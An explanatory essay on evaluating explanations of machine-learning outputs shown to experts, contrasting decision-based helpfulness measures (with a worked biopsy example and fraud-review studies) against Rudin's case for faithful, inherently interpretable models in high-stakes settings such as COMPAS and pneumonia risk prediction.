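# Helpfulness or Transparency: How to Judge Explanations Given to Experts in High-Stakes Decisions

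## Explanations of model outputs and two ways to judge them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a given output. Many of its intended users are domain experts, such as physicians, fraud analysts and credit officers, who know the subject of a decision but usually not machine learning. These experts increasingly see a model's output when they make decisions, often with an explanation. An explanation can be anything presented as showing why the model gave that output. Researchers disagree about whether to judge an explanation by the decisions experts make with it or by how accurately it shows what the model computed.

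A primary care physician might receive a photograph of a rash through the clinic's messaging system. The software also shows an image classifier's diagnosis with a confidence figure. The physician considers both the photograph and the diagnosis, then enters up to three possible conditions, the most likely first. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 153 primary care physicians a task like this with one of four displays: the diagnosis and confidence alone, a heat map, similar images, or a written rationale. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that several tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration already help clinicians identify skin conditions, often with an explanation attached.

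*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how fraud analysts at a large online merchant work through a queue of payments. A model scores every card payment from 0 to 1000 for its risk of fraud. The system automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Most of the payments that analysts review fall between those scores. Their screen shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the buyer's internet address, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst approves the payment, rejects it, or passes it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

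The physician and the analyst can each reject the model's output, and each is responsible for the result. The physician is subject to medical liability, and the analyst's employer tracks whether decisions are correct and how quickly the analyst makes them.

### What the expert may see beside the output

A method can build an explanation from the model's internals, meaning its parameters, its rules, or the intermediate values it computes. It can also build one without looking inside the model, from the outputs the model gives for many inputs. Some explanations come from neither source. Zhong (2026) examines the common methods in this way in *GFGE*, a framework for tracing the evidence behind explanations. The table does the same for the two workflows, using invented displays.

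| Kind of explanation | What the expert might see | What the method draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (LIME, SHAP) | "Unfamiliar device +70, mismatched address +110" | Input-output behavior |
| Saliency map (Grad-CAM) | The photograph with a warm patch over one edge of the lesion | Internals |
| Similar past cases | Labeled photographs of earlier patients | Usually internals; sometimes only the model's answer |
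| Counterfactual | "With a matching address the score would have been 470" | Input-output behavior |
| Rationale from a separate language model | A paragraph about asymmetry, border and color | Neither |

A feature attribution is a list of inputs with a number for how much each raised or lowered the output. LIME calculates these numbers by making many slightly altered copies of the case, running each through the model, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they apply only to cases very similar to the original.

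SHAP uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the model's score for this case and its average score over some background population. Suppose the average is 400 and the payment in question scores 580. The model gives 460 when only the unfamiliar device is filled in and the address is averaged over the background, and 500 when only the mismatched address is filled in and the device is averaged. The device therefore adds 60 if it is filled in first and 80 if it is filled in second, and SHAP credits it with the mean, 70. The address adds 100 or 120 and is credited with 110. The two credits add up to the full 180. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order or approximates that average. A different background population changes the credits even though the payment and the model stay the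 same. A variant called TreeSHAP, for models made of decision trees, does use the model's internal structure. The merchant's fraud model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, so either version could be used on it.

A saliency map attributes a model's output to parts of an image, much as other attributions do for the features in a row of data. The simplest version takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel and highlights the pixels where a small change would move the output most. Grad-CAM instead takes gradients at a late layer of the network, uses them to weight that layer's activations, and overlays the resulting coarse heat map on the image. Lipton (2016) cautioned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this kind of gradient map is only a local explanation, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

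An explanation can present similar past cases, much as doctors cite case studies to support a treatment plan. Lipton describes a method that runs the archive through the network, records the hidden-layer activations, and retrieves the cases whose activations are closest to those of the new case. A retrieval system can also measure similarity without using the model and select only cases that carry the predicted label. These cases reflect the model's prediction but not how the model reached it. Prototype networks, by contrast, compare the new image with learned examples as part of computing the prediction.

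A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. The method finds one by running candidate inputs through the model. Zhong distinguishes such a change from a feasible action in the world. In lending, for example, a higher income on the form would change the score, but knowing this does not give the applicant a way to earn it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also use the word for the nearest real case in the data with a different predicted label.

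A written rationale is the easiest display to read and the hardest to trace back to the model's decision. In the skin-image study, GPT-4V, a separate model that handles both images and text, wrote the justification for the classifier's answer. In one case, the classifier labeled a benign but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the label with melanoma criteria, including that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That statement describes the photograph and gives no information about the classifier beyond its verdict.

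When a language model makes the prediction itself, it can also write out a chain-of-thought, which is step-by-step reasoning given before or with the answer. This text at least comes from the model that made the prediction, but it is still another output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such models often produce responses that are highly plausible but not necessarily faithful. Zhong treats a generated reason as a candidate claim until further evidence, such as an intervention on the model, supports it.

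Most of these displays are post hoc explanations, added afterward to a model that people cannot read directly. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow its actual computation, such as a short scoring table. For example, Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the US credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of items like debt ratio and number of late payments.

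Some systems combine the two. The one in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) predicts a set of named melanoma characteristics and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. It then shows the dermatologist the names of those characteristics and outlines the matching image regions. The dermatologist can check that the diagnosis follows from the detected characteristics by counting them, but still can't see how the network recognized each one.

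### Helpfulness, transparency, faithfulness and plausibility

The field's vocabulary is disorganized. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports a literature review by Timo Speith that found nearly 250 properties, many overlapping or synonymous, proposed for evaluating explainable systems across 160 publications. Four terms are enough to state the dispute.

Helpfulness is how much an explanation improves the expert's decisions on the real task, counting time and the cost of errors. Guo and colleagues treat it as a causal effect, which they call the behavioral value of an explanation. In symbols, let *s* be the true state of affairs (fraud or no fraud), let *u* score each pairing of an action with a state, and let *a*₁ and *a*₀ be the expert's actions with and without the explanation. Helpfulness is then

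E[*u*(*a*₁, *s*)] − E[*u*(*a*₀, *s*)],

where E stands for the average over cases. The expert has the model's prediction in both terms. Otherwise the difference would mix the value of the explanation with the value of the prediction, and for this reason an experiment needs a prediction-only arm, a group that sees the model's output with no explanation. One way for an explanation to raise the figure is through appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation can also lower the figure by feeding automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

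Transparency is how much an explanation, or the model itself, reveals of what the model computes. Faithfulness is a narrower property, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produced the output. A statement such as "the mismatched address raised the score" may be perfectly faithful and still reveal very little. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. Other writers call faithfulness "fidelity," a word that Stumpf and colleagues prefer because "faithful" suggests trust.

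Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), specifies that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. A physician can find a rationale from GPT-4V persuasive because it uses the right clinical words.

An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The heat map would help its readers but would not describe anything the model did.

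### Where the dispute comes from

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers described their models as interpretable without a shared definition of the word. He divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else users can learn from the model, whether or not they learn how it works.

Lipton describes several grades of transparency. The strictest requires that a person, given the inputs and parameters, could step through every calculation in reasonable time. A weaker grade requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Transparency can also apply to the training procedure, for example when mathematicians can prove that it settles on a unique solution. No family of models has these properties automatically.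 A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and the weights of a linear model can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Post hoc explanations don't have to meet these demands, which Lipton saw as both useful and dangerous. People often explain their own decisions this way, and the process that makes the decision may differ from the one that produces the reasons. Developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience can unintentionally produce "misleading but plausible" ones. Lipton therefore argued that authors who claim transparency can show it directly, while those who offer post hoc explanations should name a clear objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. The two criteria already have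 separate tests here, and an explanation that passes one may fail the other.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out three levels of evidence for judging explanations, based on where the evidence comes from.

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real experts on the real task. If the system is for doctors diagnosing a disease, doctors diagnose with it, and the researcher counts errors.
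- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can stand in for experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, an exercise known as forward simulation.
- **Functionally grounded** evaluation uses no people. The researcher computes some formal stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses.

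Expert time is expensive, which makes it tempting to evaluate explanations at the levels that don't require experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted functionally grounded evaluation on the condition that someone had already validated the model or measure, for instance in experiments with people. They listed the links between the levels as open problems, and researchers have been slow to establish them. In *Moving from mythos to diagnostics*, Chen, Li and Kim describe researchers who optimize narrow technical objectives while claiming broad and often underspecified uses for their methods. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict how well the same explanations helped people with an actual task.

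Later writers mapped the levels onto the two criteria. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, says that human-grounded evaluation tests whether explanations are useful to people, and functionally grounded evaluation tests whether they accurately reflect the model. The original levels don't fit the criteria this neatly, since a count of inputs doesn't measure faithfulness. The mapping still describes the split well enough, because a researcher can score faithfulness without involving an expert and helpfulness without examining the inside of the model. Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim don't give a rule for choosing between the scores when they disagree.

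There are four competing views on how to judge explanations. The helpfulness view, shared by Guo and colleagues and by Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) in *How can I choose an explainer?*, is that an explanation for a decision-maker is valuable to the extent that it improves their decisions. The transparency view, best known from Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), is that experts facing serious consequences should have models they can read, because the usual explanation is a second model that only imitates the first. The tested-performance view, which Doshi-Velez and Kim accept for well-studied and validated systems, is that enough evidence that a system works can make an explanation unnecessary. The actionability view, from Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, is that an explanation should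 be judged by how far it leads to a concrete, tested decision or intervention that nobody would have made without it.

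## The view that explanations should be judged by the decisions they improve

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers should treat explanation methods like medical diagnostic tools, each of which needs testing for a stated use. A doctor orders an x-ray to look for a fracture and a heart monitor to catch an irregular rhythm, and expects neither to give a broad understanding of the patient's health. "Trust" and "understanding" are too vague to test a tool against, but an experiment can show whether a SHAP chart reduces a merchant's losses to fraud.

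Guo and colleagues set out the helpfulness view in a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. For the patient, a physician's understanding of the classifier is useful only if it leads to the right treatment. Explanations also take time to read, and a persuasive one can lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis. Measuring decisions accounts for these drawbacks along with the benefits. Guo and colleagues extend the approach to a refused loan applicant, who must decide which details to change before applying again.

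### Fidelity scores and user ratings

Researchers often use a fidelity score or users' ratings of how much they trust or like an explanation instead of measuring decisions, and assume that these scores and ratings show how useful the explanation is.

A typical fidelity score for a heat map measures how far the model's score falls when researchers blank out the pixels the map marks as most important. A bigger fall counts as a more faithful map. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such scores predict how much a map helps people. The 1,150 online participants studied images alongside a model's answers, some with heat maps and some without, and then predicted the model's answers on new images shown without maps.

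In one task, the model used the background, such as snow, to tell huskies from wolves. People who had trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output about 1.34 times as accurately as people who had trained without maps. In another task, where the model had misclassified half the photographs, none of the six methods helped (ratios of 0.90 to 1.00). None of the fidelity scores predicted when a method would be useful. The participants were laypeople, and the experiment tested how well they understood a model, so it bears only indirectly on how well people decide. Still, if fidelity scores don't predict understanding, there is little reason to expect them to predict better diagnoses.

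The choice of fidelity score also matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the finding that existing criteria rank the same explanations differently. A developer who reports one good score may therefore not even have shown that the explanation is more faithful than the alternatives.

People's ratings of explanations don't match automatic scores or decisions well, though they seem closer to the goal because they come from people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports only weak correlations between the usual metrics for counterfactuals and human judgments of their quality, and combining several metrics did not reliably help.

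The clearest demonstration is an experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. For half the plates it explained its answer by showing four similar plates, and for the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognized. Participants trusted the ingredient lists more and preferred them, but they caught the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar plates. Choosing between the two explanations by surveying participants would therefore have left more errors uncorrected.

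A second group did a forward-simulation version of the task and had the opposite preference, for the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to attention, since someone who has to predict the AI must study its explanation, while someone making a decision can skim or skip it. The participants were online workers judging plates of food, and experts may behave differently. But Amarasinghe and colleagues found that professional fraud analysts also became more confident with explanations while their decisions got no better. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an even worse outcome in a task modeled on matching submitted papers to reviewers. Participants who saw text highlights from standard explanation methods mostly believed that the highlights helped, but they made statistically worse matches than people who saw only the model's scores.

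### A decision problem and three values

If decisions are the standard, a researcher has to say which decision. Jessica Hullman, one of Guo's co-authors, complained in a blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), that many experiments ranking explanation methods produce little information because they define the decision task too loosely. Guo and colleagues borrow a remedy from statistical decision theory. They describe a use case by the state *s*, action *a* and utility function *u*(*a*, *s*) from the formula for helpfulness, together with:

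- a signal, meaning everything the expert can see or already believes, which includes the patient's data *X*, the model's prediction, the expert's own judgment *H* and perhaps an explanation;
- a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of signal and state.

Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows the joint distribution. Given a signal, this reasoner uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest average utility. *R*(*X*) is the ideal reasoner's average score when the signal is *X*, and *R*(∅) is its average score when it has no data about individuals and applies the best single action to everyone. No one who sees only the same signal can beat the ideal reasoner on average.

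The theoretic value of an explanation, *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), is the most that data about individual cases could improve decisions. The formula doesn't include the explanation itself, for a reason given below.

The human-complementary value, *R*(*H*, *X*) − *R*(*H*), is how much an ideal reasoner who already has the expert's judgments gains from also seeing the data. If those judgments already contain everything useful in the data, the value is zero, and an explanation has nothing useful to add. In Guo and colleagues' house-price example, the value of knowing a house's age, building material and number of bedrooms was 24.2% in average pricing error for an ideal reasoner who started with nothing, but only 9% for one who already had people's price estimates.

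The behavioral value is helpfulness, as defined earlier, and only an experiment with people can measure it. Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the other two values from existing data first, because a user study is wasted on a task where the data could hardly improve anyone's decisions.

### The biopsy example

Guo and colleagues consider the decision of whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not performing one scores a fixed amount ε either way. If a patient has probability *p* of being ill, a biopsy scores *p* on average, so the two actions are equally good when *p* equals ε, and a biopsy is better when *p* is greater.

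Suppose that ε = 0.5, that 30% of patients are ill, and that the data split patients into a quarter with a 90% risk and three quarters with a 10% risk. (The split is invented, but it matches the 30% overall rate.) With no data about individuals, a biopsy for everyone scores 0.30 and the best fixed policy, a biopsy for no one, scores 0.50. The ideal reasoner biopsies only the high-risk group and scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60. The theoretic value is the difference between 0.60 and 0.50, or 0.10.

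Suppose a clinician sees the data and the model's prediction and biopsies 60% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group. The high-risk patients score 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average, and the low-risk patients score 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42. Weighted by group size, the overall score is 0.50, no better than never doing a biopsy. With an explanation, the clinician instead biopsies 80% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group.

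| Policy | Biopsies, high-risk group | Biopsies, low-risk group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed action | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Clinician with prediction | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Clinician with prediction and explanation | 80% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Ideal reasoner | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

The behavioral value is 0.05, half of the possible gain. Without the benchmark, it would be hard to tell whether 0.05 was a small fraction of what the data allowed or nearly all of it.

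The human-complementary value depends on what the clinician knows alone. Suppose the clinician's unaided judgments follow the same 60% and 20% pattern. Half of the patients the clinician would biopsy are ill, as are 21% of the rest. An ideal reasoner who saw only these judgments would still score 0.50, so the data can add the full 0.10. If the clinician already biopsied every high-risk patient and no one else, the data could add nothing, and a trial of explanations on such clinicians would show no benefit however good the explanations were. A clinician who biopsied everyone would score 0.30, which is worse than the best fixed action, and so could gain 0.30 from an explanation, three times the theoretic value.

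All of these figures depend on ε. If ε is 0.05, which someone who greatly fears missing the disease might choose, a biopsy is right even for the low-risk group. The ideal reasoner then orders a biopsy for every patient, so the theoretic value falls to zero and no explanation can improve the decisions. Doctors disagree about such thresholds, and the same doctor may apply different ones to younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of thresholds and reporting the worst case. In this example, the worst case over all possible thresholds is zero, so the result is informative only if someone first limits the range to thresholds that clinicians might actually use.

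A utility function can also omit something that matters. A reader commenting on Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined a loan officer who learns from an explanation that the model rejected an applicant because, as a trans person, they have less job security. The officer might then approve the loan. Judged by repayment alone, the explanation has made the decision worse, but most people would say that repayment alone is the wrong measure. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the stated goal is mistaken. A hospital or lender that adopts the framework still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

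Estimating the probabilities from real records also takes care. Guo and colleagues studied chest radiographs and used blood tests to establish whether each patient had a heart problem. No two radiographs are identical, so an ideal reasoner who treated each one as a separate signal would memorize the answers and score perfectly. They therefore grouped similar images, and accepted a grouping only if its score on one half of the data exceeded its score on the other half by less than 0.01.

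### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Proposition 1 in Guo and colleagues states that an ideal reasoner who has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. In symbols,

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*),

where *Ŷ* is the model's prediction and *Z* the explanation.

The result holds because the method computes *Z* from *X* and *Ŷ*, so anyone who has those two and knows the method could work out *Z* without seeing it. Seeing *Z* therefore doesn't change the probability of each state, so the best action and the average score stay the same. Guo and colleagues derive the result from the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing a signal can never make it more informative about the state. By the same reasoning, the model's prediction is also redundant, since the model computes it from *X*.

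This is why the theoretic value has no term for the explanation. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, calls the result surprising at first and draws the practical lesson that the task sets the ceiling, so replacing a heat map with a better one doesn't raise it. Explanations help, if at all, because people fall short of the ideal, and anyone proposing a new method ought to say which shortcoming it addresses.

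Guo and colleagues suggest how explanations might help readers with different problems. A misinformed reader perceives the data inaccurately, as when a tired physician misses a faint shadow on a scan, and may find a list of features easier to absorb than the raw record. Another reader may know the odds but choose erratically for lack of time. An explanation can help this reader check the model's reasons against their own knowledge and decide how far to follow the model. This kind of explanation can't help someone who has no idea how the data, the prediction and the outcome are related, because they have nothing to compare it with. That reader needs a direct statement about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

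The proposition assumes that the ideal reasoner knows the joint distribution, which includes how often the model is right for each kind of patient. No clinician knows this about a newly installed classifier. Suppose a clinician thinks it equally likely that a classifier relies on the lungs and that it relies on a label printed by the scanner in the emergency ward. In the first case 90% of the patients it flags are ill, and in the second only 30%, the same as in the population. The clinician therefore puts a flagged patient's risk at 60% and orders a biopsy. If a faithful heat map then highlights the label, the estimate drops to 30%. With ε at 0.5, the right action is now to wait, which scores 0.5, while the biopsy would have scored 0.3 on average. The map improves this clinician's decision, although it adds nothing for a reasoner who already knows what the classifier responds to.

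The proposition holds for the ceiling, but it doesn't follow that explanations are redundant for experts. The expert may be uncertain about the model itself, and an explanation is one source of evidence about it. A hospital could also show the classifier's track record on similar patients, which may serve the same purpose and require less interpretation.

The example also shows that an explanation sometimes has to be faithful to improve a decision. If an unfaithful map had highlighted the lungs when the classifier was relying on the label, the clinician's estimate would have risen to 90%, and a patient with a 30% risk would have had the biopsy. Someone who cares only about decisions still has reason to want a faithful map here, because it helps the clinician estimate the risk correctly.

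### What a sound test needs

An early encouraging result came from anesthesiology. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) describes Prescience, a system built from the records of more than 50,000 operations. The system forecasts hypoxemia, a dangerous drop in blood oxygen, and lists the factors behind each forecast, such as a high body mass index or a fall in the volume of each breath.

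Five practicing anesthesiologists watched replays of past operations and estimated the risk of hypoxemia, in 198 cases at the start of surgery and at 523 moments during it. They saw Prescience's forecast and explanation for about half of the cases. Lundberg and colleagues scored the estimates by AUC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen case with hypoxemia above one without it; random guessing scores 0.5. Prescience raised the doctors' AUC from 0.60 to 0.76 at the start of surgery, and from 0.66 to 0.78 for forecasts of the next five minutes.

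The doctors without help saw neither the forecast nor the explanation, so Amarasinghe and colleagues object that the experiment gives no evidence for the explanation's own contribution. The study's other figures strengthen the objection, since the forecast alone could account for the entire gain. Prescience by itself scored 0.83 and 0.81, so a doctor who ignored the explanations and copied the forecast would have beaten the average of the doctors using the system. Lundberg and colleagues also noted that when doctors moved away from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

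The explanations may have had an effect the experiment couldn't detect. The doctors were only forecasting and had no patient to treat, but a warning that names the falling breath volume suggests what to adjust. To test this, anesthesiologists would need to choose interventions, some seeing only the forecast and others also seeing the reasons. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, still found no standardized way to evaluate such explanations, and evidence from prospective trials remains missing.

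Amarasinghe and colleagues apply four requirements, which they credit to Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*. A test must use the real task, with performance measures that match the organization's goals. It must also use real data from the setting and real users who do the job. Its design must isolate what the explanation adds and include enough cases to detect a difference.

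To be realistic, test data needs real proportions as well as real cases. In an earlier fraud experiment by Jesus and colleagues, half of the test queue was fraud, when the actual rate was 15%. An analyst who treats a borderline payment as suspicious will be right far more often in that test queue than in one with the actual rate.

The prediction-only arm deals with the weakness in the Prescience study. Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo arms, one that showed analysts randomly chosen features as the explanation and one that showed them irrelevant features, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address. Colin and colleagues used a similar control, a map of the visually striking parts of the image, computed without reference to the model. If a placebo improves decisions as much as SHAP does, the improvement doesn't come from the content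 of the SHAP explanation, and perhaps any extra panel on the screen makes people look more carefully.

Taken literally, the helpfulness view would credit placebo explanations, which show random features, with real value if analysts made better decisions after seeing them. A defender can accept this and add that a plain reminder to check the address would be cheaper and wouldn't mislead anyone about the model. Including a placebo arm in a trial lets an employer find out whether the reminder would be enough.

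The measure of performance has to reflect costs, because two analysts with the same accuracy can cost their employer very different amounts. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that, for the merchant in their study, approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, counting the lost goods, the fees and the further fraud it attracts. Blocking a legitimate payment costs about 0.8 times its value, since many customers pay another way and few leave for good. Their metric, percent dollar regret, adds up these losses and divides them by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. Sending a payment to a senior analyst counts as ten extra minutes of work. If a display led analysts to block ten fewer legitimate $100 payments but miss five more $100 frauds, their accuracy would improve, but the merchant would lose $700 more.

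Participants also need to know how the researcher will score them. Hullman describes studies in which researchers give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyze their choices under another. A physician who isn't told the scoring rule may reasonably biopsy anyone with a 20% risk. If the researcher then applies ε = 0.5, this caution would look like an error, and an explanation that made the physician more reckless would look like an improvement. She argues that participants should know at least the possible states and actions, the scoring rule and how common each state is.

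All this is expensive, and the merchant's study had only three analysts, the whole team available. Chen and Talwalkar propose that researchers work up to a full study with real users. They would first define a concrete use case with experts in the field, then choose explanation methods and simpler alternatives, and then evaluate them in stages, starting with cheap computer tests. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes one such test, which trains a machine learning model on exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and checks how well it predicts the right answer.

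By Proposition 1, an ideal reasoner would score the same with or without the explanation, so any difference must reflect how easily a limited learner can extract the answer. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, applied the technique to the fraud data, using 1,000 payments for training and 500 for checking. They caution that these simulated users don't reproduce the way people decide. A learner trained on 1,000 examples has different limits from an analyst with years of experience. The technique can therefore help rule out explanations that contain nothing helpful, but it can't show that the remaining ones will work.

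### Decisions that never reveal the right answer

A physician who decides against a biopsy may never find out whether the patient was ill, and a lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Critics can fairly ask how to measure whether decisions have improved when many outcomes are unknown.

For decisions like these two, the missing outcomes matter less than they seem to. The utility function in the biopsy example gives ε to every patient who doesn't have the procedure, so a hospital could score a live trial using only the results of the biopsies it performed. The value of ε can account for the harm of missed disease. Suppose that finding the disease, rather than leaving it, does nine times as much good as a needless biopsy does harm. A biopsy is then worth doing at any risk above 1 in 10, so ε should be 0.1. In a randomized trial, each arm contains about the same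 share of ill patients, so the harm they would suffer if nobody had a biopsy is about equal in both arms and cancels when the hospital compares them. The remaining difference comes from the biopsies done in each arm. A lender can likewise compare arms by the profit and loss on the loans it granted.

This gives the behavioral value but not the theoretic one, which depends on everyone's outcomes, including those of applicants the lender turned away. It also doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes, and a loan may take years to go bad. Replaying old cases with known results, as Lundberg and colleagues did, avoids the wait. But old loan files contain only applicants a lender approved, and the people deciding know that their answers won't affect anyone.

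Guo and colleagues concede that past data may be a poor guide to a choice such as which unconventional start-up to fund, and that some individual decisions have no settled measure of success. For those decisions, the helpfulness view has little to offer beyond the question of what the explanation is for. But in fraud review and most diagnosis, a chargeback or a laboratory result usually shows in the end whether the decision was right.

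### Learning over time

A trial that lasts an afternoon can't show what an expert learns from a year of explanations. An analyst might come to recognize the payments on which the model tends to fail, and then decide better even without an explanation. The fraud analysts raised this point in interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, naming continual feedback on their decisions as an important difference between the experiment and their normal work.

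The objection applies to short trials, and researchers can meet it by running longer ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest letting analysts practice with each display, reviewing their performance, and measuring only the decisions they make afterward. A longer trial could also use the method of Colin and colleagues, who showed participants heat maps during training but not during the test, so any advantage had to come from what they had learned. In the husky task, accuracy rose from 78% in the first session to 84% in the third for people trained with Grad-CAM, and from 56% to 63% for people trained without maps. Most of the advantage was there from the start, though each person's session lasted only five to eight minutes and taught them how the model behaves. A hospital would want a similar experiment that runs for months, with diagnoses as the outcome.

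Experts may not benefit more from explanations as they gain experience with them. The analysts in the fraud study were slower with TreeSHAP, which they saw first, than with random features, which they saw near the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful panels by then. Experts might also come to rely on the model and lose some of their own skill. A long trial could check for this at the end by removing the explanation, and then the prediction, from a sample of cases.

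## The view that explanations should be judged by how truly they show the model's workings

In the scanner-label example, a heat map that wrongly highlighted the lungs would have led a clinician to order a biopsy for a patient with only a 30% risk, and nothing on the screen would have shown the error. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, bases her case for readable models on this problem in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

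### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that an explanation built to imitate the original model must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the original everywhere, the organization could discard the original and use the explanation. If the two agree on 90% of cases, a credit officer who reads 200 explanations a month will see about 20 that misdescribe the model, and can't tell which ones. Rudin concludes that the officer can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the model.

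Two models can also agree on their outputs for different reasons. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race contributed, and alleged that the tool depends on race. Rudin replies that the finding describes ProPublica's model and may not hold for COMPAS. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) likewise says that a second model gives one way the black box might work, but the black box may work differently.

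An explanation can be accurate and still leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same. They show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

Experts have another reason to want the full calculation, because they often know things the data doesn't include. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already includes it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, and nobody can easily see how it affects the score.

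Rudin compares COMPAS with a simple model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the simple model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm found its rules by searching for the list with the best trade-off between accuracy and length.

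Parts of the argument go too far. Some explanations don't imitate the model. For example, software can rerun a fraud model with a matching address and report the new score, which is true, though narrow. Rudin accepts that many methods compute correct facts about a model's predictions, but wants researchers to call them "summaries" or "trends" instead of explanations. Distrust of the explanations is also a weak reason to distrust the model, since a credit officer could ignore every explanation and trust the model on its record. But the central problem remains that the reader of any approximate explanation can't tell when it fails.

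### The pneumonia model that learned the wrong lesson from asthma

The best-known evidence for readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. But a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, had learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

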